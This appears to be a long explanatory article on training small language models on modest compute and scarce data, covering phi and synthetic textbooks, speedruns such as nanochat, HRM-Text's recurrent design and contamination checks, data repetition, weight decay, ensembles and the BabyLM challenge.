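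A gap like this can have causes other than leaked test questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models with larger gaps tended to assign higher probability to GSM8K's test questions, as they would after training on those questions, but the relationship was loose. Developers can also cause a gap by collecting training data that resembles a test, or by releasing the saved version of a model that scores best on it.

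Zhang and colleagues did not test the TinyGSM models, whose gap could be larger because their training questions were modeled directly on GSM8K's. GSM1k also imitates GSM8K's style, so even a model with no gap might have learned to solve only one type of word problem.

Scores this high no longer require such a specialized recipe. In 2024, Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored above 60% on HumanEval and above 70% on GSM8K, giving one answer per problem.

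### An open version of the phi data

Microsoft released the phi models but withheld their synthetic training data and some details of how it was generated, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments or search the data for test questions. In 2024 Hugging Face published an open alternative called Cosmopedia, which contains 25 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks, blog posts, stories and instructional articles, all generated by the open model Mixtral 8x7B.

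The main difficulty was avoiding repetition, as it had been for TinyStories and phi-1. In its project summary, Hugging Face stresses the need for prompts that cover many topics with few duplicates. The team varied the source text, format and intended audience in its prompts. It also removed text that overlapped with common tests, then trained a small model on the data. That model still performed worse than phi-1.5.

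This outcome is hard to interpret. Mixtral may generate worse textbooks than the models Microsoft used, Microsoft may have chosen better topics, or some of phi-1.5's advantage may come from training text that more closely resembled the tests. Cosmopedia shows that anyone with enough computing power can use the general method, but it does not independently confirm the phi scores. Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, takes a more favorable view and counts both projects as evidence that models below two billion parameters can beat much larger ones when trained on a mixture of synthetic and ordinary text.

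### The objection that the training data resembles the tests

A fair criticism of these models is that their training data resembled the tests. phi-1's exercises have the same format as HumanEval, and TinyGSM contains, on average, more than 1,600 variations of every GSM8K training question. The most test-like data also produced the largest improvements. A general-purpose model that gets the same score without such training probably has much broader abilities.

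One defense of training models on problems like those in the benchmarks is that practice is a legitimate way to learn. GSM8K includes training questions for developers to use, and a company that wants a model to do one job should train it on that job. Another is that the practice carried over to other tasks. phi-1 got better at using libraries that its exercises never used, and the TinyGSM models did well on SVAMP.

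The replies are right that 1.3 billion parameters are enough for short Python functions and grade-school word problems, which these models handle about as well as their scores on new questions indicate. The objection still holds against the broader claim that these models match ones ten times their size. phi-1's results on unfamiliar problems support that claim only for short Python functions, and phi-1.5's results on MMLU and HellaSwag contradict it for general knowledge.

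### The objection that the teacher's compute is missing

The compute figures for these models cover only their own training, not the compute used by the larger models that wrote or selected the data. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters, though its real size is uncertain. At that size, writing each token takes about 350 billion FLOP. Writing phi-1's textbooks and exercises, up to 1.2 billion tokens, would then take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, as much as training phi-1. If a model of that size also wrote phi-1.5's 20 billion new tokens, it used about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, six times as much as training phi-1.5.

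Generating synthetic data takes less computation with a smaller teacher model. Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters for each token, so writing Cosmopedia's 25 billion tokens took roughly 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about half of phi-1.5's training compute. But the job took more than 10,000 chip-hours on H100s, according to the project's documentation as reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, while all of phi-1.5's training took 1,500 chip-hours on the older and slower A100. Training processes many tokens at once, whereas a model writes text one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Operation counts therefore understate the cost of synthetic data, and chip-hours are a better measure for budgeting.

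Training the teacher also took compute. The original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, nearly 800 times as much as phi-1. InstructGPT also required compute for a larger model, though on a smaller scale. Its reward model had 6 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the small model it helped to train.

People usually argue that the teacher's whole training cost shouldn't be charged to one small model, because the teacher already exists and serves millions of other users. Synthetic datasets can also be reused. TinyGSM cost $3,600 to generate, and later researchers can use it for free. For a developer today, the relevant costs are buying or generating the text and training the small model.

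That answer is right for a developer's budget, but it does not support the claim that good small models need little compute in general. phi-1's 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP was enough only because a much larger model was available to write training text for it. The cost of running the larger model also limits this method. Datology AI names that cost as a main constraint on having large models write training text from scratch, and describes a cheaper approach in which small models rephrase existing web pages.

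## Models trained from scratch on small compute budgets

Microsoft trained the phi models with modest compute, but it had large clusters to experiment on. Individuals and small groups have much less compute available. In *Cramming* (2022), Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein trained an encoder for one day on a single graphics chip and came close to BERT, Google's 2018 encoder, on language-understanding tasks. Later models trained on small budgets can write text and answer exam questions.

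### What small training runs cost

The table compares projects costing from under $100 to about $14,000. Willison (2026) quotes the cost of a model trained with Andrej Karpathy's nanochat. *L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) describes a model trained on one data-center chip at the University of Birmingham. The other reported costs come from *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), and *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an account of building a model mainly for Tamil.

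| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen | Hardware | Cost | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, January 2026 | about 0.8 billion | about 8 billion | 8 H100s, 3 hours | $73 | Simple conversation, GPT-2's test scores |
| L20-Edu-135M | 135 million | 13 billion | 1 L20, over 72 hours | – | Above chance on easy science questions |
| DMaS-LLaMa-Lite | 1.7 billion | 20 billion | – | about $300 | Fluent general text |
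| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 60 billion | 16 H100s, 46 hours | $1,472 | Exam questions and school mathematics, no code |
| Puro-2B, cheaper run | 2 billion | 919 billion | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s, 14 days | $4,370 | General base model, above Qwen2-1.5B |
| Puro-2B, best run | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s, 18 days | $6,890 | General base model, near Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Agaram 2.5B | 2.5 billion | – | rented and owned chips | $13,900 | Chat in Tamil, near chance on knowledge tests |

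Three entries are estimates. The nanochat sizes are calculated from the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP given in nanochat's documentation and the program's ratio of about 10.5 tokens per parameter. The cost of DMaS-LLaMa-Lite is estimated using HRM-Text's price per operation.

The dollar figures cover different things. The figures for HRM-Text and Puro-2B are the rental price of the chips during the successful run. The Agaram figure covers a whole project, including a second model based on Google's Gemma. It counts donated computing credits as money because they could have paid for other work, but it leaves out two machines the developers already owned. Anyone starting from nothing will probably spend more than the price of one run, since the first attempt seldom works.

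### The race to match GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. Karpathy's nanochat *Leaderboard* ranks training runs by how long eight H100s take to beat that model's score of 0.2565 on CORE. CORE combines 22 tests and is scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

When nanochat came out in October 2025, renting eight H100s cost about $24 an hour (Willison, 2025). Four hours of training produced a model that could hold a conversation, and about 12 hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2. By the end of January 2026, training a model that beat GPT-2 took 3.04 hours and cost about $73, roughly a 600th of what GPT-2 originally cost to train.

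Three further changes brought the time down to 2.02 hours by March 4, 2026, or about $48 at the same rent:

- Using 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, together with a slightly larger model trained on less text per parameter, reduced it from 3.04 hours to 2.91.
- Processing a million tokens before each update to the parameters reduced it to 2.76.
- Switching to ClimbMix, a training dataset from Nvidia, reduced it to 2.02.

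The new dataset accounts for almost three-quarters of the time saved. Karpathy also uses an AI agent for part of the work. According to Blockchain News' *Karpathy's nanochat Hits 2-Hour GPT-2 Training on 8x H100* (2026), the agent made 110 changes in about 12 hours and lowered the loss of a 12-layer model by 0.5% without increasing its training time.

GPT-2's level is a low target by current standards. nanochat's documentation compares a model that reaches it to a "kindergartener". Such a model can write stories and answer simple questions, but it is mainly suited to learning and experiments.

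An older race, modded-nanogpt, has an even lower target. Contestants train a model on eight H100s until its loss on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, falls to 3.28. Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes to reach that loss. *NanoGPT Speedrun* reports a 2026 record of under 90 seconds, which costs about 60 cents at $24 an hour. Much of the speedup came from Muon, a newer method for adjusting the parameters, and from code written specifically for the H100.

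A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing each next token from about 27 equally likely options. This is GPT-2 small's level, and a model at that level is of little use in itself. The methods developed in the NanoGPT speedrun are more useful. Karpathy took many of nanochat's improvements from it, and Puro-2B uses a variant of its Muon optimizer.

Small models can also be trained without rented H100s. In *nanochat-d24-base-champion*, Bl4ckd09 trained a 910-million-parameter nanochat model on one RTX 4070, a gaming card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Training took about 465 hours, or 19 days.

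### Thirteen billion tokens on one chip

To find out how good a 135-million-parameter model could get with a single Nvidia L20 chip, Li trained L20-Edu-135M first on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, then on 3 billion tokens of text chosen for education, mathematics, code and reasoning. The first stage took about 72 hours. At the chip's measured power of around 350 watts, it used about 25 kilowatt-hours, a few dollars' worth of electricity.

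Li tested the model against others of about its size on six tasks, without worked examples:

| Model | Tokens seen | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 2 trillion | 0.492 |
| SmolLM-135M | 600 billion | 0.477 |
| L20-Edu-135M | 13 billion | 0.415 |
| OPT-125M | – | 0.410 |
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.395 |

L20-Edu-135M reaches 87.1% of SmolLM-135M's average score with about 2% as many training tokens. Two models are not enough to establish a scaling law, and Li warns against reading much into the comparison because scores do not rise in proportion to tokens and the models also differ in data, hardware and training method.

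The average scores also call for caution because five of the six tasks are multiple choice. Guessing would give 25% on three tasks, 50% on two, and about zero on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. A model that only guessed would therefore average 0.292, which is 61% of SmolLM-135M's score. After subtracting 0.292 from both models' averages, L20-Edu-135M's score is 67% of SmolLM-135M's.

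Its small lead over OPT-125M, a 2022 model, is also uneven. It scored 49.6% on the easier ARC questions, compared with OPT's 39.9%, but 26.0% on LAMBADA, where OPT scored 38.6%. Educational text seems to have helped more with school science than with following an ordinary story.

Li then tried to teach the model mathematics by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers to GSM8K questions. Before this training, the model solved 24 of the 1,319 test questions. Afterward, it solved 21 when its answers could be up to 192 tokens long and 16 when they could be up to 320. When fine-tuned on worked solutions instead, it also solved 21. None of the three attempts improved the score, though differences this small could be due to chance.

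GRPO training probably failed because the model almost never answered correctly beforehand. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. At a success rate of 1.8%, a group of eight answers would contain a correct one only about 14% of the time. Li offers this explanation as a hypothesis, since poor settings or errors in extracting the answers could also have caused the failure. Li suggests first fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model or starting with easier problems.

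### Larger models on ordinary text

*Experience of Training a 1.7B-Parameter LLaMa Model From Scratch* (2024) describes training DMaS-LLaMa-Lite, a much larger model with 1.7 billion parameters, on a similar amount of text, about 20 billion tokens. As the loss fell, the model's output went from incoherent to fluent and appropriate to its context. The paper also reports that training suffers after an interruption unless developers restore the optimizer's running record of earlier updates as well as the model's parameters.

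This run used about 12 tokens per parameter, which is close to compute-optimal. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.47, the same as for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens with the same compute. A few hundred dollars is therefore enough to train a fluent base model of this size, but on far less text than people now expect for small models.

Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University trained Puro-2B, a two-billion-parameter transformer, on up to 1.4 trillion tokens (700 per parameter) of web text, code, mathematics and some synthetic text. On 15 tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, their best model scored close to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. A version trained on 919 billion tokens beat the older Qwen2-1.5B.

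The low price is largely due to the hardware. Luo and colleagues used RTX 5090 gaming cards, which they price at about 31 cents an hour, and did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The best run took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. Each dollar bought roughly three and a half times as many operations as it did for HRM-Text on H100s at $2 an hour.

The order of the text mattered too. The best run moved from lower-rated to higher-rated documents in its second phase, and the researchers averaged the parameters of six late versions of the model. Extrapolating from a cost curve fitted to cheaper runs, they estimated that reaching the same score with randomly ordered text and no averaging would have cost 2.4 times as much, or around $16,500.

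For comparison, Luo and colleagues estimate that retraining SmolLM3-3B would cost $719,000 and retraining Llama 3.2 3B over $1.5 million. Those models are larger and generally better, so the difference in cost doesn't measure waste. Still, a laboratory with a few thousand dollars can now train a general-purpose base model comparable to what a large company released in 2024. However, an investment firm lent the team computing resources for the second phase, and most individuals would still find it hard to get 96 gaming graphics cards.

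### The recurrent design of HRM-Text

HRM-Text scored much higher than its training compute would suggest. Sapient Intelligence, an AI company, and researchers at MIT introduced the model in May 2026. It has one billion parameters and trained on 40 billion unique tokens, some of them more than once, for a total of 60 billion. Its developers report 60.7% on MMLU and 84.5% on GSM8K. Microsoft's phi-1.5, which took about the same training compute, scored 37.6% and 40.2%.

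The design comes from an earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model that solved puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* verified that the earlier model scored 32% on visual puzzles withheld from the public, compared with the 41% the model's developers had claimed on public ones. ARC Prize considered the drop on the high side of normal.

An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once. HRM-Text has two stacks of 16 layers, called L and H, and uses them repeatedly:

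1. The H state starts as the embeddings of the input tokens, and the L state starts as a fixed set of numbers.
2. The L stack processes the sum of the two states, and the result becomes the new L state. This happens three times.
3. The H stack processes the sum of the two states once, and the result becomes the new H state.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the model predicts the next token from the final H state.

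Each token therefore goes through 128 layers in sequence, although the model stores the parameters of only 32. The L stack is meant to work out details while the H stack, which changes less often, maintains the wider context.

Reusing parameters saves memory but not computation. Each of the eight passes uses half of the model's N parameters, so a prediction takes 8N operations per token instead of the usual 2N. Training also propagates errors back through only the last five passes, which adds 10N. The total of 18N is three times the usual 6N and comes to about 10²¹ FLOP over 60 billion tokens. Once trained, the model needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with four billion parameters.

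The correction stops after five passes because going further made training unstable. Each pass multiplies the correction signal by the effect of the same layers, so a small amplification can compound into a very large update. Wang and colleagues began with two passes and gradually increased the number. They also rescaled the state at the end of every pass to keep its values from growing.

### Learning only from the answers

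HRM-Text did not train on ordinary documents. Every example was an instruction or question, x_q, paired with an answer, x_a. The usual training loss for such a pair has two parts:

−log P(x_q, x_a) = −log P(x_q) − log P(x_a | x_q)

The first part measures how well the model predicts the question, and the second measures how well it predicts the answer given the question. Wang and colleagues dropped the first part because a user always supplies the question, so the model is trained only to produce answers.

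In an ordinary language model, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, because otherwise the model would have access to the word it is supposed to predict. HRM-Text never has to predict the question, so the question's tokens can draw on one another in both directions. Tokens in the answer can draw on the whole question but only on the earlier part of the answer. This arrangement, called prefix attention, lets the model use the end of a long question when processing its start.

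### Which change helped most

Wang and colleagues trained six versions on the same kind of data with the same compute. The ordinary transformers use less compute per token, so they trained on about 170 billion tokens instead of 60 billion. The DROP benchmark tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage, which may require counting or arithmetic.

| Model | Loss covers | Attention | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | DROP |
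|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | everything | ordinary | 40.6% | 48.4% | 35.4% | 38.2% |
| Transformer | answers | ordinary | 47.7% | 69.8% | 47.0% | 54.2% |
| Transformer | answers | prefix | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% | 75.3% |
| HRM | everything | ordinary | 43.7% | 66.2% | 44.3% | 42.7% |
| HRM | answers | ordinary | 50.6% | 79.9% | 54.2% | 62.4% |
| HRM | answers | prefix | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% | 82.2% |

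Changing the loss and the attention raised the plain transformer's GSM8K score by 26.7 points, and the recurrent design then added 9.5. On MMLU, the gains were 12.6 and 7.6 points. In this order, most of the improvement came from the loss and attention changes, which any developer could make to an ordinary transformer. With the usual loss and attention, the recurrent design alone added 17.8 points on GSM8K, so the gains partly overlap.

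Some of the benefit of the new loss may come from the model learning to give usable answers. The plain transformer in the top row scored 39.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which guessing gives about 50%. This below-chance score suggests the model often failed to give a usable answer. With the new loss it scored 76.6%, which probably reflects both more usable answers and better understanding.

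The recurrent design still improved results. A three-billion-parameter transformer given the same compute scored 56.7% on MMLU and 75.7% on GSM8K, below the one-billion-parameter HRM on both. Other designs that reuse layers also generally beat a transformer of their own size, but they beat the three-billion-parameter transformer less consistently. Using a single stack for both the L and H roles made training unstable at one billion parameters.

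Reusing layers helps more with some tasks than others. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues that compared a model using 12 layers twice with a model using 24 separate layers, each trained on 250 billion tokens. The model with reused layers did better on mathematical word problems, averaging 34.3 compared with 29.3, but was worse at predicting text. Extra passes through the same layers give a model more steps of computation without adding parameters in which to store what it has read.

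The training data, which the experiment held fixed, may have the largest influence. All six versions learned from questions and answers, and even the weakest scored 48.4% on GSM8K. The 1.3-billion-parameter model that the phi-1.5 team trained on filtered web pages and code scored under 3%. The two models differ in other ways, but the 45-point gap is larger than the combined effect of the loss, the attention and the recurrent design. Wang and colleagues did not report training HRM on ordinary web text, which would show how much of its success depends on the data.

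### Is the comparison with other base models fair?

Wang and colleagues describe HRM-Text as competitive with models of two to seven billion parameters that took 96 to 432 times as much compute. Those models were trained mostly on broad collections of text, while HRM-Text was trained on material much closer to the tests. Stronger models wrote many of the answers in that material, and the compute comparison leaves out the compute they used.

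Before sampling, about 139 billion of the 176.5 billion tokens in HRM-Text's collection came from FLAN, Tasksource and a small third source. FLAN consists largely of older language tests rewritten as instructions, including the training questions of ARC, BoolQ, DROP, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Wang and colleagues limited how many examples they drew from each task, but HRM-Text was probably still trained on the types of questions in most of its reported tests. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), who built a larger model on the same design in *MIMIR*, also found that multiple-choice tasks dominate its training data.

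HRM-Text's scores outside those areas are much lower. When Schneider-Kamp and colleagues tested the model themselves, it scored 0% on HumanEval and was the worst of 18 models at summarizing government reports. Sapient Intelligence explains in *HRM-Text-1B* that it did not train the model on code datasets. The company also says that the released version is not a chat assistant and works best on short tasks with two to eight worked examples in the prompt.

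The competitors' scores depend heavily on how they are tested. The table lists the results of Wang and colleagues next to those of Schneider-Kamp and colleagues.

| Model | GSM8K, Wang | GSM8K, Schneider-Kamp | MATH, Wang | MATH, Schneider-Kamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 84.5% | 84.8% | 56.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 53.0% | 73.7% | 34.2% | 55.7% |
| Ouro 1.4B | 78.9% | 63.5% | 22.4% | 51.6% |

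A second team reproduced HRM-Text's results almost exactly, but found that its lead over Qwen3.5 2B shrank from 22 points to almost nothing on MATH and by about two-thirds on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues took some scores from earlier papers and measured others with a limit on answer length, which may have put models that reason at length at a disadvantage. The two teams may also have used different versions of the models.

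Wang and colleagues argue that people mainly use language models to respond to requests, so models should be trained for that from the start. Developers ordinarily add instruction-like text too, but only after training on a large amount of general text. This is a good argument for the method, but it does not make the compute ratios a fair measure of general ability. A better comparison would fine-tune the other base models on the same questions and answers before testing them, which neither team did.

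Wang and colleagues think broad factual knowledge depends more on model size and the range of training data. They suggest pairing a small reasoning model with a separate store of facts.

### The contamination test

Wang and colleagues checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data by searching it for sequences of 13 or 20 tokens that also appeared in the tests. They calculated what share of each question fell inside matching sequences and divided the questions into four overlapping groups: below 20%, 20% or more, below 80%, and 80% or more.

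If leaked questions helped, the model should do better on the questions with more overlap. For each group, the researchers calculated

Z = (group score − expected score) / standard deviation,

where the expected score and standard deviation are those of random groups of the same size. They counted contamination as significant only if Z was above 2 or below −2 in all four groups.

Only DROP met this condition, and only with 13-token sequences. Of its 9,536 questions, 2,960 had an overlap of at least 80%, and HRM-Text scored 85.5% on these. It scored 81.1% on the 5,904 questions with little or no overlap, 1.2 points below its overall score of 82.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are unlikely to explain their results.

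This check is convincing for exact copies. It might miss a test with only a few leaked questions, but so few could not raise the score much. Like the TinyGSM check, it can also miss reworded questions. According to *soft contamination*, such questions can enter training data because someone independently invents a similar problem. That risk is greater for a model trained entirely on questions and answers. The check also cannot detect the advantage of training on FLAN's training questions, because those are not copies of the test questions.

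### Repeating and extending HRM-Text

Others have repeated the result. Huang (2026) trained the one-billion-parameter model again in about 38 hours on 16 H200 chips and reported matching scores. *LoopVL* (2026) used the released code and data to train a new language model as the basis for one that also handles images. Sapient Intelligence's 0.6-billion-parameter version used half the compute and scored 78.4% on GSM8K.

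The largest follow-up is Mimir, from the University of Southern Denmark and its partners. It has 1.78 billion parameters, 0.4 billion of them in the embedding table, and was trained on English and Danish instructions, mathematics, code and tool use. The researchers used only data they considered legally permissible, and used the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to write replacements for some of the data they excluded. The first version trained for about 8,000 B200 GPU-hours on roughly 430 billion tokens, including repeats. A second version continued training to a total of about 750 billion tokens.

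| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 58.7% | 84.8% | 56.0% | 0.0% |
| Mimir v1 | 57.5% | 89.9% | 45.8% | 56.7% |
| Mimir v1.5 | 67.4% | 91.7% | 48.4% | 73.2% |

HRM-Text's inability to program therefore came from its data, not its design. Sapient Intelligence likewise reports that outside developers raised the model's coding scores to between 40% and 50% by fine-tuning it on about a billion tokens of code.

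Knowledge was harder to improve. Mimir v1 was trained on seven times as many tokens as HRM-Text but scored slightly lower on MMLU, possibly because about a quarter of its text was Danish. Mimir v1.5 reached 67.4% after about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training, about 20 times as much as HRM-Text and slightly more than the best Puro-2B run. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues still describe Mimir's factual knowledge as limited.

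In tests, running the first version's layers more often did not help it solve harder problems. Using the L stack four or five times per cycle instead of three slightly lowered its GSM8K score. A third full cycle reduced the score from 86.7% to 0.5%, because the model almost never produced a readable answer. With only one cycle, it solved nothing. The extra computation helps only in the pattern the model trained with, so a user can't get better answers by running the model longer.

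## Training when text is scarce

HRM-Text and Puro-2B were cheap to train, but they still needed billions of tokens. Many languages have far less text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian each have roughly 100 million tokens of usable web text. Yet a child can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025).

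At the Chinchilla ratio, 100 million tokens are enough for a model with only five million parameters. A developer with plenty of compute can get more out of the same text by repeating it, by training a larger model, or by training several models and combining them.

### Repeating the text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Each pass covered the whole training set in a newly shuffled order, and they measured loss on other text from C4.

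A few repeats did almost no harm. One model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size went through 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. To describe what happens with more passes, the researchers replaced D in the loss formula with a smaller number, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

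| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the original |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 10 | 7.8 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| unlimited | 16 times |

By this estimate, 100 million tokens can never be worth more than 1.6 billion new ones.

Repetition stops helping because a model learns the general patterns early and then lowers its training loss mostly by memorizing, which is called overfitting. Training loss keeps falling while loss on new text levels off and eventually rises. The formula accounts for the leveling off but not the rise, so it underestimated the final loss of the models that got worse partway through training, including some that went through their text 44 times.

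The researchers trained 93 models of different sizes on 100 million tokens, varying the number of passes over the data. They estimated from a fit that the compute-optimal model for one pass has about seven million parameters. The lowest loss came from models 20 to 60 times that size, trained for 20 to 60 passes, which took thousands of times as much compute.

Other kinds of text can also help make up for a shortage. Adding Python code to English training text helped about as much as doubling the English text, even on tests without any code. The experiments did not include a language with little available text.

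### Stronger weight decay

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model can get when compute is unlimited but the training text is fixed at 200 million tokens of web pages. With ordinary settings, both more passes over the text and more parameters eventually raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was about 3.75.

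The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each update and so makes memorizing harder. The usual setting is 0.1. The best setting was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for 600 million and 1.4 billion, or about 30 times the usual strength. Larger models then did better again, even at 140 times the Chinchilla-optimal size. Their loss followed this curve, with N in billions of parameters:

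L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

### Comparing the limits that recipes approach

Kim and colleagues compared training recipes by the loss each approaches as compute becomes unlimited, because this is the best result a recipe can get from a fixed amount of text. Scaling studies usually compare recipes at equal compute, which favors whichever learns fastest, but the ranking can change as compute grows. For a single model with strong weight decay, this limiting loss is 3.43.

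The researchers next combined several 300-million-parameter models into an ensemble, averaging their scores for each possible next token to make a joint prediction. This recipe had a lower limit than training a single model. The models differed only in their starting parameters and the order of the text. Three of them together already beat 3.43, the estimated limit for one model of any size. One explanation is that each model happens to learn different useful features of the text.

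A large ensemble did better when its members were trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than was best for a single model. A researcher comparing only single models would have rejected those settings.

| Recipe | Best or limiting loss | Text the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| One model, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
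| Many 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | – |
| Many models, each very large | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

Nobody has trained a model at any of these limits. The researchers extrapolated them from four model sizes and ensembles of up to five members, and the 3.17 figure comes from extrapolating twice. The gains they measured directly are smaller but still large. The gain from their best single model was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much text, and the gain from five 1.4-billion-parameter models together was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave similar gains.

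### Distilling several models into one

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member processes every token. Kim and colleagues therefore had eight 300-million-parameter models jointly generate new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the compute to run.

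Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher helped. A new model trained on the original text and the teacher's output reached a loss of about 3.43, although the teacher had been trained only on the original text. Other researchers have found that models get worse when they train on their own output, but Kim and colleagues attribute their success to keeping the real text in the mixture.

All this takes little compute by current standards. If each of the eight models goes through the text 32 times, training all eight takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a quarter of what phi-1 took.

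The improvement carried over to three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and physical common sense. The best ensemble beat the best model with ordinary weight decay by 9% on average, and the distilled model beat an ordinary model of its size by about 7%. The researchers ran these tests only after choosing their recipes by loss, so they could not have tuned them to the questions.

They also tried a more practical case, that of a developer with a general model and a little specialized text. They continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages from a collection of 73 billion. Eight such models run together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly better than the 39.2% of one model trained on the full collection. One model trained on the 4 billion tokens with improved settings scored 35.8%, up from 24.3% before the extra training. Running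 eight models takes as much compute as running one with 24 billion parameters, so the 35.8% score is more relevant to anyone who needs a small system.

### The NanoGPT slowrun

The speedruns that produced many of nanochat's improvements reward fast training on plentiful text. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) instead limits contestants to 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on new text wins. One track has almost no limit on compute, and others allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight H100s.

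The first entry, in February 2026, was a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a weight decay of 1.6. It trained in 47 minutes, cost about $12 and reached a loss of 3.402. By late April, contestants had lowered the one-hour record to 3.195 and the unlimited record to 3.001. The unlimited record was set by an ensemble that trained for 68 hours on 32 chips.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with a cheaper way to build an ensemble. Instead of training every member from scratch, they saved many copies of a 1.8-billion-parameter model during training:

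1. In each cycle of two passes, the size of the updates starts large and shrinks. The researchers save a copy at the end, and the next cycle's large updates push the model toward a different solution.
2. After eight cycles, the model also learns from the previous copy's probabilities for the next token.
3. A small set of unused text determines how much weight each copy gets in the joint prediction.

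With 256 passes in total, this method reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models. With 960 passes, it reached 2.987. It needed about 56 passes to match the eight models.

Mandal and colleagues describe the final result as 12.9 times as data-efficient as nanochat, which needs about 1.29 billion tokens to reach the same loss. The $12 entry was already about 3.9 times as data-efficient as nanochat. These multipliers are not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because nanochat is a much weaker baseline when text is scarce.

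The table compares scores on easy science questions (ARC-Easy and SciQ) and physical common sense (PIQA).

| Model | Training text | ARC-Easy | PIQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| nanochat | 100 million tokens | 30.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |
| q0, 960 passes | 100 million tokens | 49.5% | 67.7% | 80.8% |
| nanochat | 2 billion tokens | 52.6% | 69.2% | 80.9% |

Models trained on a text collection that leaves nanochat close to guessing can therefore, together, answer most of the easy science questions in SciQ. But the best ensemble combined 128 copies, and running them takes about as much compute as running a 230-billion-parameter model, so the result does not come from a small model. Mandal and colleagues say distillation could compress the ensemble, but they did not try it.

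### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition to train the best model on about as much language as a child hears. Its main track, Strict, allows 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. Entrants can choose their own text or use the organizers' collection of speech to children, conversations, children's books, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia.

In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, entries that repeated the text more often did better, which favored teams with more compute. Since 2025 the organizers have allowed at most ten passes over the text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) add in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that repeating the text dozens or hundreds of times does not realistically model how children learn.

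The tests measure several different abilities:

- BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. The model should find the grammatical one more probable.
- EWoK compares plausible and implausible statements to test basic knowledge of the world.
- Entity tracking asks what is in a box after a series of moves.
- GLUE tests language understanding after fine-tuning.

A separate human-likeness score compares models with people, using measures such as how long readers spend on each word. The next table gives average scores on the language tasks in 2025.

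| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 49.1 | 55.4 |

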